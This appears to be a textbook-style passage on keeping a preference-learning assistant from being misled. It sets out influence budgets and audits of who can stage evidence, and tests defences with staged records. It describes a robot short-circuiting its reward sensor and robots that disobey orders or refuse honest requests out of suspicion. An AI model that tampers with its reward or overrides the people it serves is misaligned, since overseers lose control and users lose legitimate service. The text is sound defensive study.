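gap(t) = distance between average preferences at time t with the system and under the baseline

Σ gap(t) ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

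B is the most total influence allowed over the whole period, and δ (delta) is the largest gap allowed at any time. Within these limits, the system may do whatever it expects to be best for the person. This rule is less cautious than allowing only what every possible version of the person would accept.

The formula has some odd consequences. Suppose preferences are measured on a 100-point scale, time is in weeks, B is 100 and δ is 10. A recommender that makes someone 5 points keener on jazz, permanently, uses up its budget after 20 weeks, even if the person's preferences haven't changed since the first week. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so a system could move someone by 10 points at once.

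Averages can also hide a large influence. If a system is equally likely to push someone 30 points to the political left or right, their average position doesn't change and the gap is zero. A designer could fix this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes instead of the averages.

The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing a person with how they would be without the system is inadequate when they are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. A system that helped them quit would create a large gap from that baseline, and the limit would count against it. For a teaching program, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline, because a pupil who learns nothing is a poor comparison. Choosing a baseline therefore involves judging which changes are good, and the limit was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

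Carroll and colleagues note that even "no recommender" can mean random recommendations, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Suppose that with a company's recommender, political videos make up 50% of what the viewer from the election example wants to watch.

| Baseline | Share of political videos under the baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | 22% | 28 points |
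| Random recommendations | 25% | 25 points |
| Newest first | 30% | 20 points |
| A competitor's recommender | 55% | 5 points |

With a limit of 10 points, the recommender violates the rule under the first three baselines but not the last. A company that may choose its own baseline can therefore comply by comparing itself with a competitor that has a stronger influence.

Kanwal and Tran also propose a constraint that avoids this choice. On average, the system must not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This would count against Rosa's assistant if its remarks had left her thinking that black tea contains no caffeine. To apply the constraint, the designer has to know the facts, which is easier for caffeine than for the effects of a tax. The constraint also wouldn't protect Alice from an assistant that soothed her without misleading her, for instance by changing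 the subject whenever she mentioned her health.

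## Auditing a learner and making it harder to deceive

Before releasing a learner, a designer can find out who is able to mislead it and how easily, even though nobody has settled which changes in people are wrong. The auditor first writes down the human model and lists everyone who can affect each kind of evidence. The auditor then estimates how hard it would be for each of them to induce a false goal, and what effects that goal would have. The last steps are to choose defences and test them with staged evidence.

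A hypothetical household assistant buys hot drinks for a mother, a father and their daughter. It learns from a drinks machine that logs every cup, the family's spoken ratings, and the order history in a shop's app. Once it is 95% sure which drink the family prefers, it takes out a year's subscription. The family as a whole values coffee 1 unit more than tea, but the shop earns more from tea.

### What the assistant assumes

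The auditor writes each assumption as a sentence that somebody in the house could dispute.

| Assumption | How it could fail in this house |
|---|---|
| The family picks the drink it prefers 73% of the time (β is 1) | The father drinks tea before work out of habit |
| Both drinks were available | The app left coffee off the menu |
| Delivery dates don't affect the choice | The app offers tea tomorrow and coffee next week |
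| The log reflects the whole family's tastes | The daughter makes most of the cups |
| Each choice is separate evidence | One program wrote all the orders |

The auditor can check some of these against records, such as the app's old menus. But the auditor has to ask the father about his habit, because a habit and a preference can produce the same log. The damage is greatest when choices aren't independent, because the assistant then counts one lie as many pieces of evidence.

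### What a lie costs each party

Suppose the assistant has recorded 100 honest choices, 73 of coffee and 27 of tea. It needs to see three more teas than coffees to be 95% sure that the family prefers tea, so a deceiver has to add 49 false tea choices. In a new household with no record, three are enough.

| Party | What they can change | Cost to them | What the false goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
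| Shop | Orders, menus and delivery dates in its app | Almost nothing per order | Commit the family to a year of tea |
| Daughter | The machine's log, which doesn't show who made a cup | Making 49 cups | Give her parents their second choice |
| Father's phone assistant | Ratings it gives on his behalf | Almost nothing per rating | Replace his tastes with its own guesses |
| Household assistant | When it asks for ratings, and whom it asks | Nothing, as it asks anyway | Hide bad service behind good ratings |

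A long honest record protects well against the daughter, who would have to make cups for weeks to mislead the machine, but it hardly protects against the shop, which can write 49 orders as easily as three. The auditor should therefore start with the app, even though the family has far more contact with the machine.

A year of unwanted tea is a nuisance, but the same weakness could injure the father if the assistant also used the app to choose his medicines. The auditor therefore has to repeat the estimate for every kind of decision the assistant can make.

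Some defences follow directly from the table, though the case of the shop needs more work. If the machine identified who made each cup, the assistant could take the median of the three people's tastes, and the daughter would gain nothing by making extra cups. The designer can remove the assistant's own incentive to choose a convenient moment by scoring it on the answers the family would have given to a fixed schedule of questions.

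### Letting the learner suspect staging

The designer can add the possibility of a staged record to the human model, as with the demonstrator who may be faking. Suppose the assistant starts at 50% for each drink and gives a 10% chance that the app records tea every time, whatever the family likes. The probability of seeing n teas in a row is then:

P(n teas | family prefers tea) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.73ⁿ

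P(n teas | family prefers coffee) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27ⁿ

| Teas in a row | Belief in tea without suspicion | Belief in tea with 10% suspicion | Belief that the app staged the record | Belief in tea with 10% suspicion and β at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 18% | 81% |
| 3 | 95% | 79% | 35% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 74% | 51% | 85% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 58% | 84% | 78% |

The learner's belief that the family prefers tea rises at first, because a family that prefers coffee would rarely order tea three times in a row. After that, an honest coffee lover is already very improbable, so each further order of tea mainly counts against an honest tea lover. Staging becomes the best explanation, and because a staged record contains no information about the family's tastes, the belief drifts back towards 50%.

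Gunn and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in police identity parades. They assume that 1% of parades are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make a court 95% sure of guilt. Gunn and colleagues also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant was acquitted if all the judges found him guilty.

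The assistant has to apply its suspicion to the whole record. If it instead gave each order a separate 10% chance of being false, five teas would raise its belief to 98%, because five independent faults are much less likely than one app falsifying all five orders.

The result also depends on how much random error the assistant expects. When β is 2, an honest tea lover orders tea 88% of the time, so a run of ten is less suspicious. If the assistant thought that tea lovers never ordered coffee, its belief would reach 91% after one tea and stay there, because it would expect a perfect run from an honest family.

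Motive also matters, because a shop has little reason to fake tea orders for people who already buy tea. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of staging at 2% if the family prefers tea and 18% if it prefers coffee. After ten tea orders, its belief that the family prefers tea falls to 26%, so the long run of tea orders has become evidence that the family prefers coffee.

### Deceivers who imitate honest people

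All this assumes a clumsy deceiver. A shop can avoid suspicion by staging one coffee, as a faking demonstrator can. The designer can allow for this by assuming that a dishonest app would imitate a tea lover perfectly, errors included. With a 10% chance of such an app, no record can make the tea explanation more than ten times as likely as the coffee one, so belief in tea never exceeds 1/1.1, or 91%. The app alone can never trigger a subscription, however many orders it invents. The drawback is that an honest family of tea lovers can't convince the assistant through the app alone either.

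An imitator still has to profit at some point, and that may give it away. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses this to let a player notice deception it can't explain. The paper returns to the 12-round game in which a cunning sender pretends to make random offers. The receiver is too simple to model such a sender, but it checks whether the offers look typical of any sender it knows, for instance by measuring how much a compression program can shrink the sequence. It also checks whether its winnings match its expectations. If no known type of sender passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer, which costs both players money.

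Facing that threat, the cunning sender made more varied offers and gave more away. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But the sender kept deceiving and learned to stay just inside the limits. Strict limits also made the receiver walk away from senders whose offers really were random. Alon and colleagues found no setting of the limits that worked best against every type of sender.

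For the household, the useful check is what happens to the tea after a purchase. The shop can invent orders, but it can't use up the tea in the household's cupboard, so unopened boxes there are evidence against the shop's record.

### Evidence from somewhere else

A source that the deceiver doesn't control can protect a learner better than any amount of suspicion about a source the deceiver does control. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe a household robot which discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it report the maximum. An ordinary learner can find out what the shower is worth only by standing in it, so nothing contradicts the false reading. The paper proves that a learner that treats the reading only as evidence can still do almost as badly as possible, even if only a few places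 give false readings and good places are common.

The solution is to let the robot learn about one place while it is in another, for example by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them distorts what the robot perceives while it is there. In each room, the robot perceives that the first room is worth 0 and the second 1. This must be right, because it could be wrong only if both rooms distorted the robot's perception. A robot that could assess only the room it was in could rule out just one of the four possible combinations of values.

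The theorem generalises this. If at most q places distort the evidence, the learner's average loss shrinks to zero over time, provided that it can learn about every place in one of two ways:

- from somewhere the designer knows to be safe
- from more than 2q different places, so that the accurate ones outnumber the others

Everitt and colleagues consider inverse reinforcement learning a borderline case, because a person's action mostly reveals the value of the situations that person can reach from their current one. Stories and careful human evaluations, by contrast, can cover any situation.

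By the same logic, three sources are enough for the household if at most one is corrupt. The household has the machine's log, the app and the family's spoken answers, but if the shop also supplied the machine and stores its log, it controls both the log and the app and can outvote the family. The auditor should therefore count the parties who control the sources rather than the sources themselves. The theorem also assumes that an uncorrupted source is exactly right, but a log of human choices is never exactly right.

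Agreement between sources still helps when they are noisy. If the assistant gives each of two separately controlled sources a 10% chance of being a perfect imitation, each can multiply the odds by up to ten, and together they can raise the assistant's belief to 99%. If one company controls both, the limit is still 91%.

When no second source exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the learner pick at random from the options that appear good enough, instead of the one that appears best. They tested this on a small grid with several goals worth 0.9 and one false square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on the false square, averaging an apparent reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Learners that chose at random averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, though results varied widely between runs. Choosing at random is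 a sensible precaution against rare faults, but it is weaker against a shop, which can fill the list of attractive options with its own products.

### Acting cautiously on a doubtful goal

A learner that remains unsure can limit the harm by choosing actions that would be acceptable under every goal it still considers plausible. The robot that treats Alice's reward function as evidence does this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her as follows:

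P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The training map contains no lava, so the score she gives lava has no effect on this probability. The robot therefore keeps many candidate reward functions with different scores for lava. It then looks for the route with the best worst-case result across all of them.

About 5% of each new test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it, while the cautious one reliably avoided it on the simpler maps. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but lava now produced a target reading on one and a grass reading on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted terrain into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was more likely to mistake lava for a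 target. The cautious robot had to infer Alice's goal from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw sensor readings. This made it harder to find reward functions that matched the behaviour and to work out which scores were uncertain.

The same caution suits the household assistant. Suppose a tea subscription is worth 10 if the family prefers tea and −20 if it prefers coffee, while a mixed box is worth 2 either way. At 74% confidence in tea, the subscription is worth 2.2 on average, so an assistant that maximised the average would subscribe, whereas a cautious one would buy the mixed box to avoid the possible loss of 20.

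Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, since a reward only has meaning relative to other rewards. If "buy nothing" always counts as zero, the assistant buys nothing unless a purchase scores above zero under every candidate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing new routes with typical behaviour in training. For this family, that would be the usual weekly shop.

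They acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold. A deceiver can exploit this caution. A shop that only wants to stop the family from subscribing to a rival's coffee can do so by creating enough doubt, without having to prove that they like tea.

### Asking in new situations

The assistant can reduce its uncertainty by asking about something its existing record of behaviour doesn't cover. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns to carry a cup across a table from human demonstrations. People keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether they didn't care about the laptop or were concentrating on the cup. The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, names the ones that vary most, and asks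 for new demonstrations that take them into account.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm in three ways. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The gain is small, and the researchers always gave the robot the right feature to name, so the study did not test the method for choosing which feature to ask about. In simulations that used this method, it generally beat asking about features at random.

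A deceiver could avoid these questions by being consistent. Merker and colleagues treat low variation as a sign that the person has taught a feature well, but an app that always records tea produces no variation. The analysis of unanimous witnesses suggests treating such uniformity as suspicious, so an auditor worried about deception should have the assistant ask about records that are too regular as well as those that are too erratic.

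The choice of situation matters as much as the wording. When Villin and colleagues let their learner pick the mazes for the expert's demonstrations, it often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the ordinary squares attracted the expert.

Villin and colleagues also prove that some error remains if a part of the reward isn't revealed in any available situation. If the family orders everything through the app, and the app always delivers tea sooner, the assistant may never learn whether they choose tea because they like it or because they're impatient. It needs at least one situation that the shop doesn't control, such as a free choice between two full jars in the kitchen.

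Both studies used honest demonstrators, so they don't show how well questions work against deception. Questions should make deception harder for the shop, which can't prepare false orders for a test in the kitchen. They do little against the daughter, because giving a false answer is easier for her than making 49 cups.

### What it costs to distrust people

Every defence described so far gives the assistant reasons to discount what people seem to want, and sometimes it will discount an honest request. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that. They prove that if the person makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, a robot that infers optimally does better overall than the obedient one, but it has to disobey sometimes to do so.

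The advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out some of what the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Misjudging the person's level of random error made no difference to a robot that used the best-fitting reward function, but could mislead one that also relied on a prior.

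If the mother orders coffee for visiting relatives and the assistant has a category for staged orders but none for guests, it may treat her order as an attack. The results of Milli and colleagues suggest that the designer should include more innocent explanations than seem necessary, because leaving one out does more harm than adding a useless one.

Another proposal is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether a reward function inferred from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. With a complete model, the actions nearly always match. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this did better than constant inference when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

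Obedience protects people from an assistant with a bad model of their goals, but not from orders given by someone else. If the app can place orders in the mother's name, the shop gets ten purchases during the trial period. The assistant should therefore verify who is speaking before it obeys. Once it knows the mother is speaking, it should do as she asks about the coffee, since the worst outcome is a spare jar.

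### Testing with staged evidence

Finally, the auditor tests copies of the assistant on some records known to be staged and some known to be honest. The table shows the probability each version of the model should assign to tea based on the app alone, starting from 50%.

| Record in the app | No suspicion | Suspects an app that always records tea | Suspects an app that imitates a tea lover |
|---|---|---|---|
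| 3 staged teas | 95% | 79% | 87% |
| 10 staged teas | Over 99.99% | 58% | 91% |
| 6 staged teas and 1 staged coffee | 99.3% | 99.3% | 90% |
| 73 teas and 27 coffees from an honest family | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 91% |

The simpler form of suspicion withstands the runs of tea but not the staged coffee, so a test that used only the runs of tea would wrongly suggest that it is enough. Testers therefore need to know exactly how the defences work, as the cunning sender did, and to keep adjusting their records until they deceive the learner or run out of ideas.

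Honest records are just as important in the test. The assistant that suspects imitation never becomes 95% sure, so it refuses both the shop's false subscription and the honest family's real one. Adding the machine's log as a second source solves this if the shop can't alter the log. The assistant then becomes 95.3% sure when each source shows two more teas than coffees, so honest tea lovers need a combined margin of four instead of three.

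The auditor should repeat the tests for the other routes in the cost table, including hidden coffee, early delivery of tea, ratings from the father's phone and extra cups from the daughter. For each route, the auditor should record how much false evidence it takes to change a purchase and how often the same defence blocks an honest request. If the shop later starts selling drinks machines, the auditor has to go back to the list of who controls what.
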